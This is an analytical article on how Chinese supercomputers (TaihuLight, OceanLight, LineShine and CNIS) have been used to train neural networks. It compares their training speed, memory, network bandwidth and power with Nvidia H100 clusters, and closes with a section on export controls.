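A neural network passes its input, such as an image or a text, through a series of layers. Most of the arithmetic consists of multiplying data by matrices of adjustable numbers, the network's parameters. Training changes the parameters in thousands or millions of small steps, and each step has four parts:

1. The network processes a batch of examples, and the machine stores the intermediate results of the layers, called activations.
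2. Working backwards from the error in the output, the machine uses the activations to calculate a gradient for each parameter, which shows how to change that parameter to reduce the error.
3. The nodes, which have all processed different examples, average their gradients.
4. A program called the optimizer uses the averages to update the parameters.

For the first two parts, 16-bit numbers are usually accurate enough. Besides FP16, many programs use BF16, a 16-bit format with the same range as FP32 but fewer digits.

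Training also needs much more memory than the parameters alone. Common optimizers keep two extra numbers for each parameter, so the parameter, its gradient and these two numbers take 16 bytes in FP32. A network with 10 billion parameters needs 160 gigabytes, plus room for the activations. An OceanLight node has 96 gigabytes and an LX2 processor has 32 gigabytes of HBM, so programmers must spread such a network over several nodes or keep much of it in slower memory.

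The speed of the gradient exchange depends on the interconnect. In 16 bits, the gradients of the same network take 20 gigabytes, and each node must send about twice that amount to average them across nodes. This would take a LineShine node at least 0.2 seconds per step. Larger batches allow more arithmetic per exchange, but beyond some size the extra examples improve the model less and less.

A team can time a few training steps, train a model until it does its task well, or release a model that other people use. A timing run shows that the hardware and software work together, but not that the machine can run for weeks without serious failures or that the network still learns well with the very large batches used across thousands of nodes.

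### TaihuLight: swDNN and swCaffe

The first attempts used image-recognition networks. Most of the computing time in these networks goes to convolution, which slides small filters over an image. In 2017, researchers from Tsinghua University and the Wuxi centre published swDNN, a library of convolution routines for TaihuLight's processor, the SW26010. The library rearranges a convolution into matrix multiplication and uses the chip's register links to share data among the computing cores. It reached 1.6 teraflops in FP64, more than half the chip's peak, and ran 1.9 to 9.8 times as fast as Nvidia's K40m GPU.

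That comparison favored the Chinese chip because networks normally train in FP32 or lower precision, where the GPU gains speed and the SW26010 does not. Convolution is also only part of training.

swCaffe, by largely the same group, adapted a complete training program, the open-source Caffe, to TaihuLight. Fang and colleagues measured how many images per second one SW26010 and one K40m could process while training five well-known networks:

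| Network | K40m | SW26010 | SW26010 relative to K40m |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 79.3 | 94.2 | 1.19 |
| VGG-19 | 11.2 | 5.5 | 0.49 |
| VGG-16 | 13.8 | 6.2 | 0.45 |
| GoogLeNet | 66.1 | 15.0 | 0.23 |
| ResNet-50 | 25.5 | 5.6 | 0.22 |

The SW26010 beat the older K40m GPU only on AlexNet, the network with the least computation per image, because there the GPU spent more than 40 percent of its time waiting for images from the host's memory. On the two newest networks, GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, the SW26010 ran at less than a quarter of the GPU's speed. It was still 2.8 to 7.8 times as fast as a 12-core Intel processor.

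Memory bandwidth was again the main limit on speed. One core group's 64 computing cores can reach 742 gigaflops, but bulk copies bring in only 28 gigabytes per second, so the cores need 26.5 operations per byte to stay busy. Multiplying two square FP32 matrices with *m* rows takes 2*m*³ operations and moves about 12*m*² bytes, or *m*/6 operations per byte, so the matrices need at least 160 rows. The first layers of an image network work with only 3 or 64 channels, which makes their matrices too small. In VGG-16, a core group ran the first layer at 5 gigaflops and one of the middle layers at 416.

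The chip's poor support for FP32 also made training harder. Its register links had no instructions for sending FP32 numbers, so swCaffe converted them to FP64, sent them and converted them back.

Fang and colleagues also had to redesign the gradient exchange. In their method, each node exchanges half of its gradients with one partner, then a quarter with another, and so on, until every node holds the finished sum for one small part. The nodes then collect all the parts through similar exchanges in reverse order. With the usual numbering of nodes, the partners in the largest exchanges are in different supernodes and must use the slower central network. The team renumbered the nodes so that only small exchanges leave a supernode. By their formulas, on 1,024 nodes this cuts the data that each node sends to other supernodes, in each half of the procedure, from 75 percent of the gradients to 0.3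 percent.

On 1,024 nodes, ResNet-50 trained up to 928 times as fast as on one node. AlexNet, which has more than twice as many parameters to exchange and needs less arithmetic per image, trained 715 times as fast with 256 images per node and 410 times as fast with 64, when communication took 60 percent of the time.

These tests used 2.5 percent of TaihuLight. At the best measured speed, training ResNet-50 for the usual 90 passes through ImageNet, a collection of 1.28 million labelled photographs, would take about six hours. Fang and colleagues report speeds but not the accuracy of a trained network. They released swCaffe as open-source software, so other users of the machine could train with it.

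### OceanLight: BaGuaLu and its trillions of parameters

OceanLight's processor had the FP16 units that TaihuLight's lacked, and researchers soon used them to train much larger networks. BaGuaLu (2022), a training system from Tsinghua University and several partners, ran on 96,000 nodes with 37.4 million cores. It trained transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, with a mixture-of-experts design.

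In an ordinary transformer, every token (a word or piece of a word) passes through all the parameters. A mixture-of-experts model replaces some layers with many alternative versions, called experts, and a small routing network selects one or a few of them for each token. Adding experts increases the number of parameters but hardly changes the arithmetic per token. Such a model therefore needs a lot of memory relative to its computation, and a machine with so many nodes can supply that memory.

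BaGuaLu used data parallelism for the ordinary layers, so every node had a full copy of their parameters and processed its own examples. It divided the experts among the nodes because no node could hold them all. At each expert layer, the nodes sent each token to the nodes holding its chosen experts, which processed it and returned the results. In the backward pass, the gradients took the same route in reverse. The nodes also averaged the gradients of the ordinary layers across the whole machine.

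This exchange of tokens is difficult for OceanLight because every node may have data for every other node, and the central network is slow. The memory requirement is easier to meet. BaGuaLu's largest model has 174 trillion parameters, or 1.8 billion per node if spread evenly. At 16 bytes each, they would take up about 29 of the node's 96 gigabytes.

BaGuaLu sustained just over one exaflop in mixed precision on a model with 14.5 trillion parameters. That is about a fifth of the FP16 peak of the nodes it used, a good result for a whole-machine run with so much communication. The larger run showed that the software could handle 174 trillion parameters, a number its developers compared to the number of synapses in a human brain.

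Tom's Hardware went further in *China Builds Brain-Scale AI Model Using ExaFLOPS Supercomputer*, reporting that Chinese scientists had trained a 174-trillion-parameter model that could serve many purposes, from autonomous vehicles to scientific research. No published test results seem to exist for a finished model of that size or for the 14.5-trillion-parameter one, and neither appears to have reached outside users.

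The number of parameters is also a poor measure of the computation used in training. In 2021, another team trained a mixture-of-experts model with 10 trillion parameters on only 512 GPUs in ten days. BaGuaLu's exaflop speed is better evidence of what OceanLight could do than the number of parameters in the model.

### Networks that describe quantum systems

The best-documented networks trained to completion on OceanLight were tiny by comparison. They describe grids of spins, which behave like small magnets that point up or down. The quantum state of a 36 by 36 grid assigns a number to each of its 2^1296 possible arrangements, too many to store. Instead, a network can take one arrangement as input and return its number.

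Training such a network requires no data set. The program samples arrangements, estimates the energy of the state that the network describes, and changes the parameters to lower that energy. The goal is the ground state, which is the state with the lowest possible energy, so the better of two approximations from this method is the one with the lower energy.

*Bridging the Gap between Deep Learning and Frustrated Quantum Spin System* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2021) trained a network of 106,529 parameters for a 24-by-24 grid on more than 30 million cores. The previous record for this problem was an 18-by-18 grid. *2^1296 Exponentially Complex Quantum Many-Body Simulation via Scalable Deep Learning Method* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2022) increased the grid to 36 by 36 and the network to 421,953 parameters, using up to 39.5 million cores.

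Sampling suits a very large machine because each process can keep a copy of the whole network and explore arrangements independently. A single small network input could not keep a process's 64 computing cores busy, so Li and colleagues let each process follow many separate chains of arrangements and feed them to the network together. With all the software changes, the most time-consuming step, which used an updated swDNN for the convolutions, ran 90 to 130 times as fast as on the managing cores alone.

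Both teams also trained the network on a 6-by-6 grid first, then continued training on larger grids from those parameters instead of random ones. This is possible because a convolution applies the same filters at every position on a grid, whatever its size.

Liang and colleagues report a weak-scaling efficiency of up to 94 percent between 10.4 and 39.5 million cores, and a strong-scaling efficiency of up to 72 percent. The optimizer limits the scaling. It uses a matrix with one row and one column for each parameter, which takes 1.4 terabytes in FP64 for 421,953 parameters. On 160,000 processes with the smallest batch, the optimizer step took 39 seconds for the smaller network and 300 seconds for the larger one, which had about four times as many parameters. With a billion parameters, the matrix would take 8 exabytes, so little can be inferred about language models from this kind of training.

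The physical results were good. On an 18-by-18 grid, the network's energy was 0.045 percent lower than the best earlier result, which a Japanese team had calculated on Fugaku. On a 10-by-10 grid it was 0.03 percent higher, which is slightly worse. These energies come from the 106,529-parameter network, not the larger one that Liang and colleagues used in their performance tests. They also trained a 113,815-parameter network for a model of moving electrons and compared its energies with earlier calculations, but those had assumed different conditions at the edges of the grid.

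### Atomic forces on LineShine and a GPU-based machine

By 2026 the Chinese teams had moved on to networks with billions of parameters. *Breaking the Training Barrier of Billion-Parameter Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* describes networks that predict the energy of a group of atoms and the force on each one. Chemists usually calculate these values with density-functional theory, which is about a hundred times slower. The training data were 473 million arrangements of atoms, including molecules, crystals and catalysts.

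These networks are harder to train than language models. The force on an atom is the rate at which the energy changes as the atom moves, so the program must differentiate the network's energy output to get the forces, then differentiate again to find how each parameter affects them. This doubles the arithmetic and the memory. The networks also need FP32 to be accurate enough, so the hardware's fastest units, which work at lower precision, sit idle.

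The team used LineShine and the "China New-generation Intelligent Supercomputer" (CNIS), apparently the Sugon cluster that the 2026 Gordon Bell winners also used. CNIS is much closer to an ordinary AI cluster than LineShine is. Each node has two 64-core host processors and eight accelerators. Each accelerator has 64 gigabytes of HBM with a bandwidth of 1.8 terabytes per second, and reaches 32.7 teraflops in FP64, 65.5 in FP32 and 470 in FP16. CNIS has an FP16 peak of 21 exaflops, about twice LineShine's, and an FP64 peak of 1.5 exaflops, a little over half of LineShine's.

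The networks are mixture-of-experts models, in which an atom's chemical element determines which experts process it. The program can therefore identify the experts it needs before each step. It fetches only those and divides them among the processors so that each gets a similar amount of work. It also splits the remaining parameters and the atoms across groups of processors.

The team made different changes for each machine. On CNIS, it halved the traffic to and from the experts by compressing the data from FP32 to FP16. To reduce the loss of accuracy, it scaled the numbers separately for each chemical element, because atoms of the same element have similar values.

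PyTorch, the standard software for training networks, is designed for a GPU that can calculate and communicate at the same time. To imitate this on LineShine, the team divided the 38 cores of each cluster so that 32 calculate, 5 handle communication and 1 runs the operating system. While the cores work on one layer in HBM, the chip's copy engine fetches the data for the next layer from the slower DDR5 memory. These changes cut the time per step for the largest network from 40.7 to 8.1 seconds on an eighth of the machine.

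| Network with 11.5 billion parameters | LineShine | CNIS |
|---|---|---|
| Compute chips | 40,960 | 45,056 |
| FP32 peak (exaflops) | 4.9 | 3.0 |
| Speed in the training loop (petaflops) | 1,200 | 1,048 |
| Share of FP32 peak | 24% | 36% |
| Speed including start-up (petaflops) | 1,033 | 762 |
| Share of FP32 peak | 21% | 26% |
| Weak scaling, from an eighth of the machine to all of it | 90% | 94% |
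| Strong scaling, same range | 51% | 54% |
| Speedup from the software changes | 5.0 times | 2.9 times |

LineShine was slightly faster overall, but CNIS used its hardware better. Strong-scaling efficiencies are low because, with fewer atoms on each processor, the matrices become smaller and harder to compute efficiently, and the gradient exchange takes up more of each step.

The speeds including start-up come from runs of 1,000 steps. Based on the published step times, each run lasted about 65 minutes on CNIS and just under three hours on LineShine, which used larger batches. Start-up took 18 minutes on CNIS and 24 minutes on LineShine. These runs covered at most about 6 percent of the training data.

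The team used the networks with 2.47 and 11.5 billion parameters only for these tests. Because it lacked time and computing power, it fully trained only a third network, with 1.09 billion parameters, of which 190 million are active for any one input. The paper does not name the machine that trained this network. The network was the best or tied for best of four leading models on 8 of 20 accuracy measures, which makes it useful by the standards of its field. Training UMA, one of its rivals, took 21 days on 256 Nvidia H200 GPUs.

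It is less certain that a full run at LineShine's speed would give an equally good model. In a test on 1 percent of the data, raising the batch size from 512 to 4,096 arrangements increased the final energy error by less than 10 percent, but LineShine's batches reached about 15,000.

### Satellite images on LineShine

The fastest reported training run on LineShine used BF16. In *Transforming the Use of Earth Observation Data*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026) describe a transformer that restores satellite images after an existing method has compressed them several thousandfold. The transformer fills in the missing detail using the compressed data, the place and date, and what it learned from older images.

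With 6.3 billion parameters, the network trained at 1.54 exaflops on 20,480 nodes, or 15.7 percent of their BF16 peak. Weak-scaling efficiency was 76 percent. Counting only the forward and backward passes, the speed was 2.16 exaflops. Few others have trained networks at this scale on machines without accelerators. The only other example the team lists used 16,384 of the Fujitsu processors found in Fugaku and reached about 2 percent of peak.

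LineShine's hardware was far from easy to use. Before the team changed the software, a single node needed 51.3 seconds for one training step:

| Software on one node | Seconds per step |
|---|---|
| Manufacturer's mathematical library | 51.3 |
| Planned use of the HBM added | 26.3 |
| New routines for the matrix and vector units added | 7.7 |
| Faster communication added | 6.1 |
| Framework overhead overlapped with calculation | 5.0 |

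The network's data do not fit in the HBM, so the team had to plan which data to put there. They timed every type of operation with its data in each memory. In the forward pass, only the results of the attention layers, which relate the parts of an image to each other, benefited much from HBM, so the other results stay in DDR5. All operations in the backward pass benefited, and most of their data are short-lived, so the team reserved almost all of the HBM for them. A slightly larger network with 8 billion parameters did not run until the team placed the data this way.

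Read speed also depended on which high-bandwidth memory (HBM) held the data. A cluster reads its own HBM at 450 gigabytes per second, the HBM of another cluster on the same die at 230, and the HBM of the node's other processor at 45. Zhang and colleagues therefore had the four clusters on each die split the work on each image and exchange data through shared memory.

The new matrix routines brought the largest gain. They choose between two block shapes based on the sizes of the matrices, to keep as much data as possible in the cache for reuse. The last gain came from reducing PyTorch's bookkeeping overhead, which had taken up 24 percent of the time. On a GPU, large operations hide this overhead. Zhang and colleagues moved the bookkeeping to a separate thread that runs while the other cores calculate, which cut the overhead to 2 percent.

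The speed of 1.54 exaflops is an average over the last 10 steps of a 20-step test, which took about two minutes in all. The team calculated the number of operations with a formula, as is common for transformers.

Another test compared the training error on the full machine with that on four nodes, starting from the same pretrained network. The full machine reached in 50 steps an error that four nodes had not reached after more than 5,000. Zhang and colleagues present this as a benefit of training at full scale, but the full machine had processed about 50 times as many images by then, so the test shows faster training but not more efficient computing.

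They also tested the quality of the restored images on pictures of 1,000 cities, a much smaller set than the global archive that the full-machine runs are meant for. At about 6,100-fold compression, the network raised a standard score for structural similarity from 0.59 to 0.92, where 1 is a perfect match. The typical error per pixel fell much less, from about 22 to 18 percent of the full range. The restored images look right but are not accurate measurements. In one of three settings, the error in a vegetation index rose slightly.

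Results were better on coarser tasks. A small network that classified land cover from restored images lost 1 to 4 points of average precision, from about 85 percent, in a test of only 896 images. Prior knowledge of a place helped less than one would expect from the paper's argument. A version trained on earlier images of the test cities scored 0.859 for structural similarity, against 0.847 for a version trained without images of those cities.

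### No documented large language model

No published account seems to describe a large language model that anyone trained from start to finish on TaihuLight, Tianhe-2A, OceanLight, Tianhe-3 or LineShine. BaGuaLu came closest, with the right type of network and a whole exascale machine, but its known results are speeds and model sizes. In most of the projects, the largest network that a team timed was much larger than the largest one whose quality it reported:

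| Project | Machine | Largest network timed (parameters) | Largest network with reported quality (parameters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| swCaffe | TaihuLight | about 140 million | none |
| BaGuaLu | OceanLight | 174 trillion | none known |
| Quantum systems | OceanLight | 421,953 | 113,815 |
| Atomic forces | LineShine, CNIS | 11.5 billion | 1.09 billion |
| Satellite images | LineShine | 8 billion | size not stated |

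Someone may have trained such a model without publishing it, since the institutions that withheld the benchmark scores of OceanLight and Tianhe-3 could also have withheld a language model. But Chinese developers publish many language models, and one trained wholly on a domestic supercomputer would have been good publicity.

The teams also had reasons to stop training early. Except for the 2021 quantum paper, the work on the exascale machines was mostly for Gordon Bell Prize entries or similar attempts at record speeds, which need only a few minutes on the whole machine. A full training run would have occupied most of a national supercomputer for days or weeks, leaving little capacity for other users. The atomic-force team had access to two exascale machines and still lacked the time to train its larger networks.

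## How the machines compare with clusters built for AI training

In 16-bit arithmetic, LineShine has about the same peak speed as 11,000 Nvidia H100 GPUs, and OceanLight matches about 6,000. At least one American cluster for AI has more than 200,000 accelerators. But LineShine has more memory and network bandwidth for each 16-bit operation than a typical H100 cluster.

### Peak speeds in GPUs

The H100, which Nvidia introduced in 2022, is a convenient unit of comparison because many well-known models were trained on it. Its peak speed in FP16 or BF16 is about 989 teraflops. Nvidia also advertises 1,979 teraflops, but that figure assumes that the chip can skip half of the multiplications because one of the numbers is zero. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that makers' headline speeds usually include this doubling, and lists only the lower, "dense" speeds. The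 calculations here also use dense speeds.

Each LineShine node has an FP16 peak of 482.4 teraflops, so the machine's 22,680 nodes have a combined peak of 10.9 exaflops. That is equivalent to about 11,100 H100s at 989 teraflops each. OceanLight has 107,520 processors at 55.3 teraflops each, for a total of 5.9 exaflops.

| Machine | Lowest-precision format with its own arithmetic | Peak in that format (exaflops) | Equivalent in H100s |
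|---|---|---|---|
| TaihuLight | FP32 | 0.125 | 130 |
| Tianhe-2A (accelerators only) | FP32 | 0.17 | 180 |
| OceanLight | FP16 | 5.9 | 6,000 |
| LineShine | FP16 | 10.9 | 11,100 |
| CNIS | FP16 | 21.2 | 21,400 |

The table counts only floating-point formats and omits Tianhe-3, whose 16-bit speed is uncertain. CNIS is the cluster of GPU-like accelerators from the atomic-force project. TaihuLight and Tianhe-2A have no FP16 units, so they would have to train in FP32, while H100 users would choose a 16-bit format. On that basis, all of TaihuLight, the world's fastest machine until 2018, equals about 16 servers with eight H100s each.

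### A training run the size of Llama 3.1

Meta put the training of Llama 3.1 405B, its largest language model of 2024, at about 3.8 × 10^25 operations. The time such a run takes is

time = operations ÷ (peak speed × utilisation)

where utilisation is the share of peak that the training program sustains. Meta reported about 40 percent on its H100s. At 40 percent, LineShine would sustain 4.4 exaflops and finish in about 100 days.

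The measured results on LineShine are much lower. The fastest reported training run on the machine, for the satellite-image network, reached 15.7 percent of the BF16 peak. At that rate LineShine would need 256 days. BaGuaLu reached about a fifth of the FP16 peak on OceanLight, and Guo and colleagues got 22 percent there in a flame simulation that ran its networks without training them.

| Machine | Days at 40% utilisation | Days at the measured share |
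|---|---|---|
| OceanLight | 185 | 370 (20%) |
| LineShine | 100 | 256 (15.7%) |
| 16,000 H100s, about as many as Meta used | 70 | 70 (40%) |

All these times assume that the whole machine works on one model without interruption, but a national supercomputer has other users, and a real run loses days to failures and restarts. The 15.7 percent utilisation comes from a 20-step test of an image network. Language-model software might do better after a year of tuning, or worse in its first version. Dongarra reports that LineShine's software can keep the matrix units more than 40 percent busy on calculations such as transformer attention layers, so higher utilisation is conceivable, but nobody has published a utilisation figure for a complete training run on the machine.

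LineShine could therefore probably train a model of Llama 3.1's size in three months to a year. By late 2026 that model is more than two years old. Matsuoka (2026), in *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026–2030*, assumes that the largest training runs grow 2.5-fold each year. Two years of growth at that rate would raise Llama 3.1's 3.8 × 10^25 operations to 2.4 × 10^26. LineShine would need 1.7 years for a run of that size at 40 percent utilisation, and 4.4 years at 15.7 percent.

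LineShine is large enough to train less ambitious models. Matsuoka, of RIKEN, the Japanese institute that runs Fugaku, estimates that a leading company's largest training run in 2026 costs $1.5 billion. He estimates that matching the previous generation of models costs about $40 million, because developers can start from a freely available model and train it further. If the computation shrinks in the same proportion, such a project would occupy LineShine for about 40 days, even at 15.7 percent utilisation.

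### The size of the largest clusters

Colossus 1, which Elon Musk's company xAI built and now leases to Anthropic, has more than 200,000 accelerators and draws roughly 300 megawatts, according to Matsuoka. If each accelerator were only as fast as an H100, the cluster would have an FP16 peak of 198 exaflops, 18 times LineShine's. At 40 percent utilisation it would do the Llama calculation in six days, though sustaining 40 percent is harder on so many chips. OpenAI and its partners say they aim for 10 gigawatts in their Stargate programme, more than 30 times the power of Colossus 1.

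Clusters built for AI training mostly do not appear on the TOP500 list. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The supercomputer race no longer means what it used to*, describes HPL, the benchmark used to rank the list, as a distraction for the companies that build these clusters. Lockwood (2026), in *ISC'26 recap*, thinks the list is still a good guide to the best machines for simulation. LineShine's first place is therefore weak evidence of China's rank in AI computing.

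### Why FP64 speed does not carry over

Microsoft's Eagle, seventh on the June 2026 TOP500 list, has an HPL speed of 561 petaflops, about a quarter of LineShine's, but its peak FP16 speed may be slightly higher. An H100 has an FP64 peak of 67 teraflops. If Eagle's H100s reach 66 percent of their peak on HPL, as El Capitan's chips do, the machine has about 12,700 of them, with a combined FP16 peak of 12.6 exaflops.

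The difference arises because the H100 gains more speed from shorter numbers than the LX2 does. An H100 is about 15 times as fast in FP16 as in FP64, compared with four times for an LX2. A machine with H100s therefore has almost four times the 16-bit speed of an LX2 machine with the same FP64 speed. The two chips are close in FP64 efficiency, with 96 gigaflops per watt for the H100 and 87 for the LX2.

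The register layout of the LX2's matrix unit would allow a larger gain. A 512-bit register holds 32 FP16 numbers instead of eight FP64 numbers, so one instruction could produce 1,024 products instead of 64. But the chip's stated FP16 peak works out to only 256 products per core in each clock cycle. Tom's Hardware's *China bypasses US GPU bans with 1.54 exaflops LineShine supercomputer* reports that the chip reaches 960 trillion 8-bit integer operations per second, or about 1,000 products per core in each cycle. The LX2 thus has far more multipliers for 8-bit integers, which can be useful for running a finished model, than for the 16-bit floating-point numbers that training usually needs.

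GPU makers have devoted much of their chips' silicon to low-precision arithmetic. According to Dongarra's 2026 slides for a course at Argonne National Laboratory, GPUs provide more than 99 percent of El Capitan's speed. In TOP500's figures, Frontier is 8.4 times faster on HPL-MxP than on HPL, El Capitan 9.2 times and Aurora 11.5 times, compared with 3.6 times for LineShine. The largest gain on the list is 24.4 times, for CHIE-4, which Japan's SoftBank built with Nvidia GPUs.

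Harold (2026), in *China's LineShine tops the TOP500, and it did it without GPUs*, infers from LineShine's small gain that the machine has no dedicated low-precision hardware and is "comparatively ordinary at AI". The hardware claim is too strong, since LineShine's matrix units have an FP16 mode and the machine reached 72 percent of its peak on the test.

The gap grows if a team can train in FP8, an 8-bit floating-point format that the Chinese company DeepSeek used for much of the arithmetic in training its V3 model. An H100 is twice as fast in FP8 as in FP16. Lockwood writes that LineShine has no 8-bit support, while Dongarra lists 8-bit integers but no FP8. If either is right, an LX2 gains nothing from FP8 training, and LineShine would then equal only about 5,500 H100s.

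### Memory for each operation

A processor can reach its peak speed only if data arrive fast enough. The Chinese processors do better in this respect than their HPCG record suggests, because they have so little 16-bit arithmetic capacity to supply with data.

| Chip | FP16 peak (teraflops) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Bytes per 1,000 FP16 operations | Fastest main memory (GB) | GB per FP16 teraflop |
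|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SW26010-Pro (OceanLight) | 55 | 307 | 5.6 | 96 | 1.7 |
| LX2 (LineShine) | 241 | 4,000 | 16.6 | 32 | 0.13 |
| Nvidia H100 | 989 | 3,350 | 3.4 | 80 | 0.08 |
| AMD MI300X | 1,307 | 5,300 | 4.1 | 192 | 0.15 |

An LX2 has almost five times as much memory bandwidth for each FP16 operation as an H100, and even OceanLight's chip has 1.6 times as much. GPUs need less because training consists mainly of large matrix multiplications, which reuse each number many times. The extra bandwidth can still speed up other steps of training, but it cannot make up for a shortage of multipliers.

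LineShine's 1.45 petabytes of HBM are also more than the 0.89 petabytes in 11,100 H100s, but the memory is divided into much smaller pieces, which is a drawback. Training Llama 3.1 405B in FP32 takes about 6.5 terabytes for the parameters, their gradients and the two extra numbers the optimizer stores for each parameter. One copy would fill the HBM of 81 H100s, or about ten servers. On LineShine it would fill the HBM of about 100 nodes, split into about 1,600 pieces of 4 gigabytes, one for each cluster of cores. Activations would need additional memory in both cases.

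Programmers can put some of this data in slower memory. The optimizer needs its extra numbers only once per step, so they can be kept in each node's 512 gigabytes of DDR5. But planning where to put the data was already laborious for the satellite-image network, which is about one sixty-fourth the size of Llama 3.1 405B. Splitting a model into more pieces also increases the number of messages between chips.

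### The network

A LineShine node can send 200 gigabytes per second, which is 0.41 gigabytes per second per FP16 teraflop. In a typical H100 cluster, each GPU has its own 400-gigabit port to the network, or 0.05 gigabytes per second per FP16 teraflop. LineShine's nodes therefore have eight times as much network bandwidth per teraflop.

The advantage shrinks over longer distances. From a diagram Lu showed at the June 2026 conference, Lockwood infers that the nodes could use only about an eighth of their bandwidth if all of them sent data across the machine at once. Dongarra's figure for the bandwidth between two halves of the machine implies about a fifth. Even an eighth is still 0.05 gigabytes per second per teraflop, about what an H100 cluster has if its upper network layers run at full speed.

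H100s also have a second, much faster network, Nvidia's NVLink, which directly connects the eight GPUs in a server at 450 gigabytes per second in each direction, or 0.46 gigabytes per second for each teraflop. That is close to LineShine's ratio, but LineShine offers it to larger groups. Lockwood thinks the 128 nodes of a frame, which is half a cabinet, can all communicate at full speed. Together, those nodes have the FP16 speed of about 62 H100s.

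In the blog post *China's exascale bet against GPUs*, Singh compares LineShine with a newer version of NVLink that gives each GPU 1.8 terabytes per second, counting both directions. A whole LineShine node has 0.4 terabytes per second. Singh considers the lower figure deliberate, because LineShine's nodes do not have to pass activations between separate GPUs every few milliseconds. That is true for a program that fits in one node, but a model that fills the memory of 100 nodes has to pass activations between them, in smaller portions than on GPUs.

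Good ratios on paper have not yet produced high utilisation. In the satellite-image test, about 29 percent of the time went to the gradient exchange, the optimizer and other work outside the forward and backward passes. Even without that overhead, the machine would have reached only 22 percent of its peak. The larger problem was keeping each node's matrix units busy.

Lockwood suspects that part of this is inherent in the design. A GPU uses many threads together on one matrix multiplication, while each LX2 core computes its own small block of results. The LX2's approach is better suited to the small or oddly shaped matrices found in many simulations. Lockwood expects it to use more energy per operation and to be less suited to the huge matrices of a transformer.

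### Power

The H100 does about 1,410 gigaflops per watt in FP16 and the LX2 does 350, so the LX2 needs about four times the power for the same speed. LineShine's processors alone draw up to 31 megawatts at the machine's FP16 peak, while 11,100 H100s would reach the same peak on 7.8 megawatts.

Whole installations differ less in power use, because networks, cooling and other equipment also draw power. Colossus 1 draws about 1.5 kilowatts for each accelerator. At that rate, the equivalent GPU cluster would need 17 megawatts, while LineShine drew 42 during HPL. A run like Llama 3.1's, at 40 percent utilisation, would use about 100 gigawatt-hours on LineShine and 40 on the GPUs.

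At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, the price Matsuoka uses for American data centres, the extra electricity would cost about $5 million, a small sum beside the price of either machine. The number of chips is a much harder limit. To match the 198 exaflops of Colossus 1, China would need 18 LineShines, with more than 800,000 LX2 chips, and about 760 megawatts. Huawei also relies on large numbers of chips in its CloudMatrix 384, which joins 384 of its Ascend AI accelerators over optical links. It outperforms a 72-GPU Nvidia system but uses much more power.

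### Do we still need GPUs?

Dongarra, Torsten Hoefler and Matsuoka argue in *Do We Still Need GPUs?* (2026) that processors like the LX2 are the better long-term design. The paper is short, and a longer companion presents the measurements. Matsuoka's summary is that general-purpose processors with matrix units, fed by HBM and a larger, slower memory, could take over work that now goes to GPUs. The LX2 has this design, which Matsuoka traces back to Fugaku's processor. That chip also combined general-purpose cores with HBM, but it had neither matrix units nor a second, slower memory. Matsuoka writes that LineShine's arrival means the route "is no longer hypothetical". All three have long worked on supercomputers, and Matsuoka's institute, RIKEN, runs Fugaku, so Matsuoka has some stake in the argument.

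LineShine's makers stress that its all-CPU design removes the traffic between a host processor and its accelerators. Xinhua's *China's LineShine tops supercomputer ranking with all-CPU architecture* (2026) lists data-transfer overhead, complex programming and underused hardware as weaknesses of machines that combine CPUs with GPUs. Dongarra's report on LineShine adds that matrix units inside the processor suit "AI for science", where a program keeps switching between simulation and neural networks.

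This argument is convincing for mixed programs but weaker for training a large model, because the parameters and activations can mostly stay in the GPUs' own memory, leaving little traffic to remove. The atomic-force project gives the most direct test, because one team trained the same network on both kinds of machine. CNIS, which has accelerators, sustained 1.5 times as large a share of its FP32 peak as LineShine did.

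The case is stronger for inference, which means running a finished model. The machine must read the model's active parameters from memory for each word or part of a word it generates, so Matsuoka measures inference hardware by its memory bandwidth. LineShine's HBM supplies 181 petabytes per second, as much as 54,000 H100s. Matching LineShine's arithmetic speed would take a fifth as many. Per watt, the LX2's memory bandwidth is about 20 percent higher than the H100's, but that of Nvidia's later B200 is about 40 percent higher than the LX2's.

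The LX2's small memory is a drawback here too. Matsuoka estimates that GLM-5.2, a Chinese model with 744 billion parameters, needs about 750 gigabytes of fast memory in an 8-bit format. That takes ten of Nvidia's H100s, three of its newer GB300s or 24 LX2s, and using more processors means more traffic between them. Matsuoka calls LineShine "not yet evidence of superior AI-inference economics" and places it a few years behind on measures that matter for AI. He thinks it does prove that a country can build such a machine at full scale from its own processors and HBM, without Nvidia's programming platform, CUDA.

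Software also favours GPUs. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* finds that GPUs keep their lead even where rival chips match or exceed their specifications, as much because of software and tools as because of the chips. The LX2 partly addresses this by using the standard Armv9 instruction set and running PyTorch. Lockwood adds that AI developers adapt their models to widely available hardware rather than to unusual hardware. He thinks the LX2 is unlikely to appear in other machines, which would give developers little reason to adapt to it.

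Lockwood and Harold were writing about LineShine, not replying to the three specialists. Lockwood does not consider its weakness in AI a failure, because he sees it as a machine built for FP64 and not presented as an AI system. Harold concludes that export controls have so far stopped China from building an AI supercomputer. CNIS is a counterexample, with twice LineShine's peak FP16 performance, though it is small compared with Colossus 1.

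GPUs could also regain some of the work for which matrix-equipped CPUs look best. Nvidia's recent chips have few FP64 units, which should make them poor at simulation. *FP8 is All You Need (Part 1)* (2026) proposes splitting each FP64 number into small pieces, multiplying these on the plentiful FP8 units and reassembling the result. Nvidia's B300 is up to 50 times worse than the H100 when it relies on its own FP64 units, but the paper estimates that this method could bring it within 7 percent of the H100 or put it ahead. The saving depends on how much computation a program needs to split the numbers, which is still an open question. If it needs little, a country with enough AI chips could also use them for simulation, while LineShine's processors would still have only modest 16-bit speed for training.

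## Why supply and export rules differ for AI chips

The 2015 decision kept American processors from four Chinese institutions. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted access to advanced chips for every customer in China, and to the tools, foreign factories and memory that Chinese companies would need to make substitutes. Demand also differs, since a supercomputing centre orders tens of thousands of processors once and uses them for years, while China's AI companies want hundreds of thousands of chips and soon want faster ones.

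### From four institutions to a whole country

Under the 2015 listing, an exporter mainly had to check who the customer was. Most Chinese companies could keep buying the same Intel chips.

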